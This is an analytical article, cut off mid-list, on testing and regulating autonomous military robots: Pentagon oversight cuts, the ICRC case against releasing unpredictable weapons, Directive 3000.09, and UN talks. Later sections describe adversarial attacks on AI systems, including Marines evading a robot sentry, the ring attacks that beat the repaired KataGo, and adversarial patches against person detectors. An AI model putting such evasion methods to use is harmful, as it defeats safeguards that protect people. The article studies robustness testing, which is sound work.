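In Ukraine, robots face an enemy that is really trying to destroy them. Ground robots there have mostly carried supplies and evacuated the wounded, but according to Breaking Defense, reports of robot assaults have become more common in recent months. In a few cases, drones and ground robots, reportedly controlled by soldiers miles away, have taken Russian positions with no infantry nearby.

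Some faults become obvious quickly in these conditions. An operator whose screen goes blank knows within seconds that something has failed, and a workshop can start on a different radio or antenna the same day. The best-known fix of this kind is the fibre-optic drone, which both armies began to fly after jamming cut the radio links to ordinary drones. Its operator controls it through a thin glass cable that a jammer cannot affect. Crews of ground robots can report just as quickly that a robot is stuck, has lost contact or has broken a wheel.

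The speed of repairs is harder to establish. Measuring it requires the date a robot first failed in a particular way and the date a repaired version reached the unit. Breaking Defense gives neither date for any robot in Ukraine, so its account supports the claim that combat changes how armies use robots, but not the claim that repairs take days or weeks.

American programs provide some rough figures. In April 2026, Bell's soldiers struggled to fly three drones with one operator. When he was interviewed some months later, a company from the brigade was testing swarm technology in Montana and could fly three to five with fewer problems. Young said that retraining RACER's model for a new environment now takes a day instead of the usual weeks. He was talking about unfamiliar terrain, however, and an enemy's disguise may be harder to learn.

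Retraining a robot's model is only part of the repair when the enemy finds a trick that works against it. Suppose developers need three weeks to collect recordings of the trick, three weeks to retrain the model, a week to test it and a week to install it on every robot. The repair takes 56 days, or 36 if retraining takes only one day. If the enemy finds a new trick every 60 days and each works until the repair arrives, faster retraining reduces the time the robots are vulnerable from 56 days in every 60 to 36.

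| Time to repair | Share of the time the robot is vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 56 days | 93% |
| 36 days | 60% |
| 6 days | 10% |

This is the best argument for learning in use. Against such an enemy, a robot that passes an excellent trial but is then updated once a year will be vulnerable most of the time, and a worse robot with a six-day repair cycle may soon be safer. But the calculation assumes that every repair works and that the unit discovers each trick as soon as the enemy starts using it. The second assumption is doubtful for perception.

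### What combat cannot supply

When a robot fails to detect an intruder, it produces no alert and no log entry, so the failure is harder to notice than a broken wheel. Testers in a trial can count these misses because they know where every intruder was. A unit in combat learns about a missed intruder only if the intruder does something noticeable.

Suppose 100 enemy scouts approach a robot sentry over several months, and it reports 60 of them. Of the 40 it misses, 10 go on to attack the camp, and 30 look around and leave. The unit knows of only 60 detections and 10 misses, so it would calculate a detection rate of 86 per cent, when the true rate is 60 per cent. If the scouts became more disciplined and only two of the 40 revealed themselves, the apparent rate would rise to 97 per cent, even though the sentry had not improved.

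Other gaps also make the robots' results look better than they are. When the enemy destroys a robot, its recordings may be lost too, so engineers see less of the worst failures. A robot that fires at a decoy may log the shot as a success.

Combat also makes it hard to tell whether a repair worked. If a unit installs new software and loses half as many robots the next month, the software may be better, the fog may have lifted, or the enemy may have moved its best troops elsewhere. Testers can separate these causes by running the old and new versions on the same day, in random order, against the same opponents. A commander in combat could do this too, but would have to send some soldiers out with the version everyone believes is worse.

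Learning from combat also endangers the people present. When the eight Marines got past DARPA's robot in the traffic circle, people laughed. If a robot sentry misses eight real attackers, the soldiers relying on it may die before anyone can report the fault. False alarms from an armed robot can kill civilians, who never agreed to be part of the learning process. Early use is easiest to defend for robots that carry supplies, and hardest for those that guard people or choose targets.

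The next enemy may not fight like the present one, so the lessons an army learns by adapting its robots to Russian tactics in Ukraine may not apply in another war. The US Army is learning about those tactics second-hand, often without the sensor recordings it would need to retrain a detector.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's testing office

If robots reach units early, someone other than their developers and enthusiastic users should document their failures. For major American weapons, much of this work falls to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that Congress created in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Its staff oversee the armed services' tests, and it reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

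In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office cut to a maximum of 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. His memo, which Military Times quoted in *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the deployment of the best systems. Hegseth put the saving at $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

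Sources differ on the office's size before the cuts. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) put it at 94 employees, while GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, some of which may have been vacant. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without making weapons less safe. Others told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, that weapons might reach troops sooner, but that the cuts risked the loss of critical independent oversight.

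A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. In August 2026, members of the House and Senate armed services committees described further findings from the audit in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The office was overseeing 173 programs, down from 265. It had also lost its analysts from IDA and, for about two months, access to the central test data that IDA manages. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

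The lack of documentation matters for robots because learning from use depends on someone writing down what failed. The programs that move fastest also get the least scrutiny. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes, according to the letter. It is unclear whether the office oversees any of the ground robots from the year's exercises. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require some oversight of fast-track programs.

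In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Carroll Quade, its acting head, wrote that the office had continued to provide "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations". Congress has passed a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. The letter's signatories said in August that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement and had not justified the cuts, and they asked Hegseth to reverse them. They also asked for the return of the office's unclassified annual reports, all of which the Pentagon had removed from the office's website by 31 July.

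## The case that no trial is enough to release an autonomous weapon

Fast repairs and independent testers help only if someone can find a weapon's failures before it kills the wrong people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, doubts that anyone can do this for some autonomous weapons and wants governments to ban those weapons.

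Autonomous weapons are more dangerous than a sentry that radios for help. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets on its own once an operator has switched it on.

### The argument in steps

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. It proposed limits on all other autonomous weapons, covering the kinds of target and the area, duration and situations of use, and a requirement that a human be able to step in.

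The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons rests on an argument about evidence. The ICRC does not set it out as a proof, but its steps are roughly these:

1. Nobody should release a weapon without good reason to expect that it will attack only lawful targets in the place where it is used.
2. Tests supply such a reason only for conditions that resemble the tested ones.
3. In an open environment, against an enemy who adapts, the weapon will meet conditions that do not resemble them.
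4. Neither knowledge of the weapon's design nor a human supervisor makes up for the missing tests.
5. So nobody should release such a weapon into such an environment.

The second and third steps depend on the size of the state space and on an enemy who looks for conditions the testers left out.

The fourth is more open to dispute. Engineers may one day understand detectors well enough to predict their failures from the design, but they cannot yet. A human supervisor can help, but only with enough time and information to notice a mistake. If the human has to choose every target, the weapon is no longer autonomous under the directive.

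If "good reason" in the argument's first step means certainty, the argument also rules out artillery and human soldiers. It has to mean that the rate of wrongful attacks is tolerably low. The Pentagon takes this view in its directive. It asks developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets", but it gives no figure for an acceptable level. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can show that a weapon's error rate is low enough, and partly about how low it must be.

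### Missing a fighter and shooting a civilian

An armed robot can fail to see a combatant, or it can mistake a civilian for one. The contest in the traffic circle measured only the first failure. Everyone who approached the robot was a Marine playing an opponent, so there were no civilians for it to misidentify. A robot that never reacted to anything would have lost all eight times without ever endangering a civilian.

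Reducing one of the two failures can increase the other. Suppose 50 fighters and 2,000 civilians pass an armed robot in a month. Soldiers evade it easily in a trial, so its developers make it react to weaker evidence.

| | Fighters it would fire at | Civilians it would fire at |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 30 of 50 (60%) | 2 of 2,000 (0.1%) |
| After the change | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |

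A second trial with the same soldiers would show a rise from 60 to 90 per cent and look like a success, even though the share of civilians among the people the robot would shoot had risen from 6 to 31 per cent.

Telling fighters from civilians is also harder than detecting people. Under the laws of war, civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Whether someone is a lawful target may therefore change within minutes, even if he is carrying the same rifle. A detector output of "person" with a score of 0.9 does not show whether that person is a lawful target.

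Testers could run a live trial to see whether the robot misidentifies people. Some role players would act as farmers, medics or surrendering soldiers while others tried to trick the robot into choosing the wrong person. The robot would carry no ammunition and would log each time it would have fired. A commander would learn more about the danger to civilians from this trial than from trials in which people try to approach the robot undetected.

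Testers would need a very large number of encounters to show that the robot rarely makes mistakes. If it wrongly targeted none of 2,000 role players, and the encounters were independent, testers could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below about 0.15 per cent, or three wrongful attacks for every 2,000 civilians. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 at the same confidence takes almost 30,000 encounters without an error, and a hundred actors who each walk past 300 times are a poor substitute for 30,000 different people.

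Misidentification is in one way easier to test than evasion, though. Civilians do not try to make the weapon misidentify them, so results from a representative sample of them remain useful, whereas a sample of enemy tactics soon goes out of date. This weakens the third step of the argument where civilians are going about their lives undisturbed, but war soon disrupts those lives. People under fire run, crawl and hide beneath whatever they can find. A detector may confuse a frightened family under a tarpaulin with a fighter trying to evade it, particularly if engineers have just retrained it to detect Marines in boxes. The enemy can also deliberately make misidentification more likely by dressing fighters as civilians or placing decoys among houses to draw fire.

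### Human mistakes and limited uses

Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that people make these mistakes too. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. If a machine makes fewer such errors than a frightened crew, banning it will lead to more deaths.

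This reply is strong because it replaces an impossible standard with one that testers can measure. They could send the same mixture of fighters and civilians past a robot and past human guards, under the same time pressure, and count both kinds of error. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for an armed ground robot, so for now the reply justifies running the test but not releasing the weapon.

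Average error rates would not be enough to justify release either, because robots with identical software can all make the same mistake. Suppose that 1,000 human guards each see a surveyor carrying a tripod, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for a weapon and firing. About ten surveyors will be shot. A thousand robots with identical software might all hold their fire, or they might all shoot. Their average error rate over many unusual objects could be the same as the humans', but far more people could be shot on their worst day. However, one software update might correct all 1,000 robots faster than any army could retrain its guards.

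A further reply is to limit where the weapon may be used. Suppose tests in a particular kind of terrain have shown that it wrongly attacks fewer than one in every 10,000 civilians it encounters. If it is active there for ten minutes and at most five civilians are likely to pass, it would wrongly attack at most 0.0005 people on average. If it spent a month in a town and encountered civilians 20,000 times, the same rate could mean two deaths, and the rate would no longer be trustworthy because the tests were done in different terrain.

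Both the ICRC and the Pentagon support limits of this sort. The ICRC proposes them for every autonomous weapon it would not ban, and the Pentagon requires autonomous weapons to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) explores design constraints as one way to reduce the risks, alongside meaningful human control and oversight over a weapon's whole life. Constraints also reduce what testers have to cover. But they depend partly on the enemy's cooperation, since an opponent can move into a village that lay outside the test conditions.

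### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic surroundings "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure covers decoys and other enemy countermeasures as well as software errors. If the ICRC is right that no test can produce such confidence for certain weapons, the directive, strictly applied, would keep them out of service.

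Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. They must verify that the tests assessed performance under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the approved ones.

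The directive does not require a live adversarial trial of perception. It specifically names cyber testing, but not testing against people trying to fool a sensor in the field. A scripted enemy might satisfy the wording. For software changes after the first operational test, the directive calls for automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, so an updated detector could reach troops without being tested against a live opponent.

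The directive also requires no senior review for weapons that defend bases or vehicles by attacking objects under an operator's supervision, though these weapons still need testing. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent need. A provision in the U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would make giving notice of such waivers a duty under federal law. The directive does not cover unarmed robots, and DARPA's robot in the traffic circle was apparently unarmed.

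Outsiders know little about how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version came out, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Officials have been less forthcoming since the 2023 revision. In an October 2026 GAO report, officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and seeing through camouflage, the two tasks for which a live opponent would be most useful.

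### A revision in progress

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the 2023 directive and told it to review the text every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the 2023 version appears to be the latest public one.

The memorandum still calls for testing and evaluation, and it orders officials to submit standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days. It also defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is a stricter standard than showing that a weapon works within a limited use. But its overall aim is faster adoption. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision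 compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force.

Others want the directive to cover more. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that picks targets and assigns drones to them, as well as the drones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions. The definition's scope matters for testing because a trial of a drone's camera would not reveal an error in software elsewhere that had already chosen the target.

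In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that the magazine calls unprecedented.

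### The test manual and a British rule

DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, is more detailed than the directive but does not appear to require a live adversarial trial. Such a trial would fit within the manual, because the manual recognises deliberate deception as a threat and operational tests are supposed to be realistic. But a team could follow its guidance on withheld test data and combinatorial testing without facing an opponent in the field.

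Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It puts the ministry's ethical principles for AI into practice and makes named senior officers responsible for applying them. One principle is that AI systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. A trial against soldiers could help demonstrate this, but JSP 936 does not appear to require one either.

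A rule requiring a live adversarial trial would have to set the opponents' level of access, the time they get and the winning condition. Otherwise a program manager could comply by choosing a weak opponent, because either a month with specialists who know the model or an afternoon with eight recruits could satisfy the rule.

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

International law already obliges many countries to examine a weapon before they use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

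Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects. For a conventional bomb, much of the evidence is measurements, such as how far it lands from the aim point, how often the fuse fails and how wide an area the blast covers. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews recommends examining the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism.

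A reviewer assessing a bomb can leave the commander to decide, at the time of the attack, whether the people below are lawful targets. An autonomous weapon makes part of that decision itself, so the reviewer needs to know how often it decides wrongly and in what circumstances. Beyond overall accuracy, the reviewer would need separate error rates for civilians, surrendering soldiers and the wounded, measured under the conditions of intended use, and a record of what the testers did not try. A trial of evasion does not measure these rates, but a reviewer should still want to see the results because they may show that the weapon recognises people by something as crude as a tall outline.

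Article 36 does not prescribe any test, live or otherwise, and it does not require governments to publish their reviews. Two countries could buy the same weapon, review it using very different evidence and reach opposite conclusions without anyone outside their governments finding out. Retraining a detector may change its errors as much as a new sensor would, so governments also have to decide how large a change to a weapon requires a new review.

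### The UN talks after November 2026

Since national reviews vary so much, many governments want a common international rule. They have been negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that diplomats have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

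Support for some kind of control was broad before the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A group of seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

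The conference did not adopt a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. In a session that ended on 21 November, it asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also describes a failure to agree on a specific negotiating mandate. The talks will continue until 2028.

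Accounts differ on who was responsible for the outcome. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) blames Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blame opposition from both Russia and the United States.

In September, *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reported that negotiators had already weakened the draft text by removing a requirement for a human to check the target before a strike. Without that check, protecting civilians depends more on the weapon's ability to recognise them, and so on whatever tests a government chooses to run. No international rule on autonomous weapons will set a standard for those tests soon.

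### Which weapons the argument covers

The argument that no trial is enough applies fully only when an autonomous weapon will meet people and conditions that nobody could list in advance. It therefore does not rule out every autonomous weapon.

| Weapon | Setting | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that shoots down missiles | Around a warship at sea | Weakly, because targets are few in kind and civilians are usually absent |
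| Munition that homes in on military radars | Wherever the enemy puts a radar | Partly, because it recognises the signal but not the people beside it |
| Munition that attacks tanks | Desert or town | Partly in the desert, more strongly in the town |
| Gun that fires at anyone in a fenced zone | Closed border strip | Partly, because a lost civilian or a surrendering soldier may be inside |
| Robot that picks out fighters among residents | Town | Fully |

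Even the easiest targeting tasks need care. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The batteries had human operators, and their task of detecting fast-moving objects in the sky was far simpler than recognising a combatant in a crowd.

The ICRC's proposed ban on all autonomous weapons that target people therefore goes further than this argument alone can justify. A gun covering an empty, fenced strip might pass every reasonable test and still be banned. The ICRC also relies on an ethical objection to letting a machine decide to kill a human being. Test results cannot settle that objection, because it would stand even if the machine never made a mistake. The argument about testing also applies to some weapons that attack only objects, such as an anti-tank munition released in a town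 full of lorries and buses.

The conclusion is also provisional. It would no longer hold if a better way to predict a detector's failures from its design undermined the fourth step. Bondar and Mande warn that waiting has drawbacks, because Russia is already using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. They call for experiments in American training and exercises. A ban on release need not prevent such experiments, since the directive distinguishes fielding from "testing, exercises, or experiments".

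Those who want to release a robot that would pick out fighters in a town should bear the burden of proof. They would need to publish, or at least show an independent reviewer, how often it selected civilians as targets in trials where opponents tried to make it do so. No military is known to have produced that figure for any such robot.

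## Whether repairs hold when the opponents try again

If DARPA's engineers had retrained the robot in the traffic circle on boxes, somersaults and fir branches and then invited the Marines back, it would probably have caught anyone who repeated those tricks. It is much less certain that it would have caught a Marine who tried something new, and several of the views on live trials depend on whether it would. Early fielding works only if repairs hold, because an army that fixes each fault in six days gains little if the enemy finds another in one day. The case against releasing some autonomous weapons rests partly on the opposite assumption, that an adaptive enemy will keep finding conditions nobody tested.

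### What the robot learns from a repair

Each time the red team beats the robot, engineers study the recordings, change something, and test the robot again. For a learned detector, the change is usually more training data.

Suppose the robot misses all 20 people who approach under a cardboard box. The engineers add 5,000 pictures of Marines under that box, labelled "person", and the retrained robot detects 20 out of 20 in a retest. It may have learned to treat any large object moving by itself as suspicious, to recognise cardboard boxes in general, or to recognise only this brown box on this road. The retest cannot show which, because any of the three would produce a perfect score.

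Once engineers have trained a robot on a trick, that trick is no longer an independent test. Keeping the retest recordings out of the training data does not fully solve the problem, because engineers who know about the trick can still adjust the detection threshold or the sensors until the robot detects it. Testers also need to try tricks that differ more and more from the examples used in the repair.

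| Test after the repair | What a good result would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same box on the same road | The robot remembers its examples |
| A different box, person and place | It recognises people under boxes |
| A barrel or a rolled-up tent | It recognises people hidden in objects |
| A trick that nobody has recorded | It has become harder to fool in general |

Testers could also withhold some successful methods of attack from the engineers. If the red team found six, the testers could show the engineers three, chosen at random, and use the other three once, after the repair. This would leave known weaknesses unrepaired for a while. It would also be a weaker test than a new opponent, because the same people came up with all six methods, which may have a lot in common.

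### Crawling and rolling past alarms

Nuclear sites have long had a routine for retesting intruder alarms. *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers sensors such as microwave beams, infrared beams and tensioned wires. The sensors should detect anyone weighing at least 35 kilograms who walks, runs, jumps, crawls or rolls through the perimeter, with the crawling and rolling done at about an inch a second. The guidance included rolling some twenty years before the Marines somersaulted towards DARPA's robot.

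Guards cross every segment of the perimeter at least once every seven days, and each crossing should set off an alarm. At least twice a year, and after any repair, the site runs a harder test. Testers look for the weakest spot in each segment and the approach most likely to succeed there. They then make 30 attempts. If they cannot try every approach equally often, they use the most difficult one more. They test the segments in random order so that the time of day does not favour one of them. The guide recommends looking for weaknesses in bad weather.

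The sensor has to detect all 30 attempts, although 29 detections in a row would be enough to meet the design goal of a 90 per cent detection rate with 95 per cent confidence. If the sensor misses someone and the testers find a fault, they repair it and start a new set of 30. Starting again is sensible because the earlier attempts tested the sensor before it was repaired.

Repeated retests can still let a bad repair pass by luck. A sensor that detects exactly 90 per cent of intruders will pass a set of 30 about 4 per cent of the time. If ten successive repairs change nothing and each is followed by a new set of 30, the chance of at least one pass is about 35 per cent. If the testers find no fault, the guide also allows ten more attempts and accepts 39 detections out of 40. That result supports a 90 per cent detection rate with only about 92 per cent confidence. Anyone judging a repaired robot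 therefore needs to know how many times it failed before it passed.

The guide limits alarms as well as misses. Its goal is at most one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day. A false alarm has no apparent cause, and a nuisance alarm has a harmless one, such as an animal. Nuisance alarms depend heavily on the location, so sites should collect data on them for a year after installing a new system.

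Other American agencies have similar procedures, so the Pentagon would not have to invent this kind of test for a robot sentry. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Physical Security Systems Assessment Guide* (2016) includes performance tests for perimeter sensors, cameras and alarm displays. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security Technology Testing and Evaluation Manual* (2021) includes tests after installation to check that performance has not declined. The Army Corps of Engineers' specification for military construction, *Electronic Security System Acceptance Testing* (2023), covers detection probability, confidence levels and unwanted alarms.

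However, NRC staff call the guide "technically out of date" in the agency's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* and note that new technologies need different tests. The NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft revision, keeps the 30 attempts and the same detection goal. It also quotes a federal rule that requires security staff at sites with the most sensitive nuclear material to verify performance after equipment has been serviced. The 1997 version is still the latest one issued, according to the NRC's *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, a list last updated in September 2026.

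Testers can use the same five movements on a microwave sensor for years, because it responds to a body disturbing its beam and testing doesn't change how it responds. They understand the physics well enough to use a metal sphere in place of a crawling person. The developers of a robot's detector, however, would soon add all five movements to its training data. The detector could then pass every scheduled retest and still miss someone who moves differently.

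### How repairs to a Go program failed

Researchers have tested this problem thoroughly in the board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the retest.

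The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This worked in 95.7 per cent of games even when KataGo used 4,096 search steps before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. The ring attack also beat the unrepaired KataGo, so the repair had not created the weakness. The researchers found it only after they had blocked the easier trick. Soldiers may also wait until one trick fails before looking for another, since a squad that can already fool a robot with a box has little reason to try anything else.

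The adversary otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. Other people later used the attack against several other leading programs.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with such rings. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Go has been un-solved*, these positions had previously been too rare for the program to learn a general way of handling them. After two months of the new training, its evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically. By May 2023 the original ring adversary could not win any of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps. But after more training,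 the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. The first was this training on ring positions, which KataGo's developers had continued and expanded. The second was nine rounds in which the researchers trained an adversary, then trained KataGo against it. The third was a Go program they built on a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was causing the weakness.

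The table gives the share of games that adversaries won against each repaired program. Search steps per move, where known, are in brackets.

| Repair | Attack known before the repair | Attack trained after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% | 95.7% (4,096) |
| Ring positions, to May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 42% (65,536) |
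| Transformer network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that every repair had worked. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with stones arranged differently inside or around it. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these variations about equally easy to defend against. A robot with a similar weakness might learn to detect people in cardboard boxes but miss someone in a wheelie bin.

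One new attack, completely different from the others, got KataGo's December 2023 version to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 steps. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and of newer rings to the training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 steps.

The best evidence on fresh opponents comes from the program that had gone through nine rounds. The researchers trained another adversary against it without using any of the intermediate versions, just as a new red team would come without having seen the earlier trials. This adversary used less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defended program. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 steps but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore gave the program some protection against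 an opponent it had never met, though the ninth adversary still won 42 per cent of games with many more steps.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they suggest that training on enough varied attacks might protect the program completely. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. Robot developers may face a similar imbalance, since retraining a model can take a day, but someone has to think of each new disguise and record it outdoors.

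A later study, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), reported better results with a network that combines the usual design with transformer parts. In a test using 24 games from the earlier research, the attack's probability of success was 23.91 per cent against this network, compared with 70.44 per cent against a conventional one. However, the games came from an adversary trained against KataGo, not against the new network. The pure transformer also did well against an old adversary, then lost 78 per cent of its games to a new one.

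### From a board to a field

The Go results show that a system can defeat every attack used in its repair and still lose to a new one. They can't be used to estimate how often this will happen with robots, because a robot's opponents work under very different conditions from a Go program's.

A Go adversary can train against a frozen copy of its target for as long as its owners will pay for computing. Training the original ring adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single graphics processor, about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo itself. The adversary could also check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. A squad in a field gets only 24 attempts in an eight-hour day if each takes 20 minutes, and it may learn only whether the robot raised an alarm.

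Failure is also more dangerous for the attacker in war. A Go adversary that wins 42 per cent of its games exposes a serious weakness in the defender, and it can play again after each loss. A soldier whose disguise works that often will probably be caught or shot. A repair that only makes a trick unreliable could therefore help a lot in the field, particularly if the enemy cannot practise on a captured robot.

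In other respects, Go should be easier to defend. The board is small and fully visible, only certain moves are legal, and KataGo already played far better than humans. A sentry must handle rain, darkness and blurred images as well as tricks. Tseng and colleagues also point out that playing Go well does not fundamentally conflict with resisting attacks, whereas in other fields the two goals may conflict. A sentry that flags boxes and bushes more readily may raise more false alarms. But a robot can have a second kind of sensor or a human guard nearby, and KataGo had no such help.

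### Training detectors on attacks

Adversarial training automates much of the cycle, so engineers do not have to invent each attack themselves. For a person detector, software first calculates a printable pattern that lowers the detector's score and pastes it onto people in the training images at different sizes, angles and brightnesses. The detector then trains on these images, which keep the label "person". The software calculates a new pattern against the updated detector, and the process repeats many times.

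Adversarial training can protect against new patterns, but only of the kind the software searches for. If the software can only change pixels inside a patch on a person's chest, it will never produce a somersault or a fir tree. Engineers would have to record those tricks or build a simulator that can generate people in any position, and someone would still have to decide what the simulator could vary. Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as somewhat effective for image classifiers, but resource-intensive.

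RAND's patches worked far better on digital images than in the field, so if a detector is trained only on digital patches, much of its training may go to attacks that would fail outdoors. Testers have to print some patterns, including types the developers left out of training, and wear them in front of the real camera to find out whether the training helps in the field.

Results for other robots and sensors are mixed. RAND's radar detector recovered after retraining on simulated reflectors, but we can't infer from that how it would handle a different kind of decoy. Google DeepMind's robot arm also improved under some changes that were absent from its new training data, so retraining can help with conditions it didn't include. No opponent was controlling the lighting, though, and an opponent would look for changes where retraining hadn't helped.

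### A trial that could settle the question

A trial of a repaired robot sentry could combine methods from nuclear sites, the Marines' contest and the Go experiments, though this is an inference, not an established procedure.

1. Testers first run the robot without an opponent. People walk up normally at different distances, and the testers record the detection and false-alarm rates. The NRC guide similarly asks sites to record a sensor's initial performance so that they can spot a later decline.

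2. The organisers state the winning condition, as in the traffic circle. Adding a time limit and an equipment requirement would be an inference.

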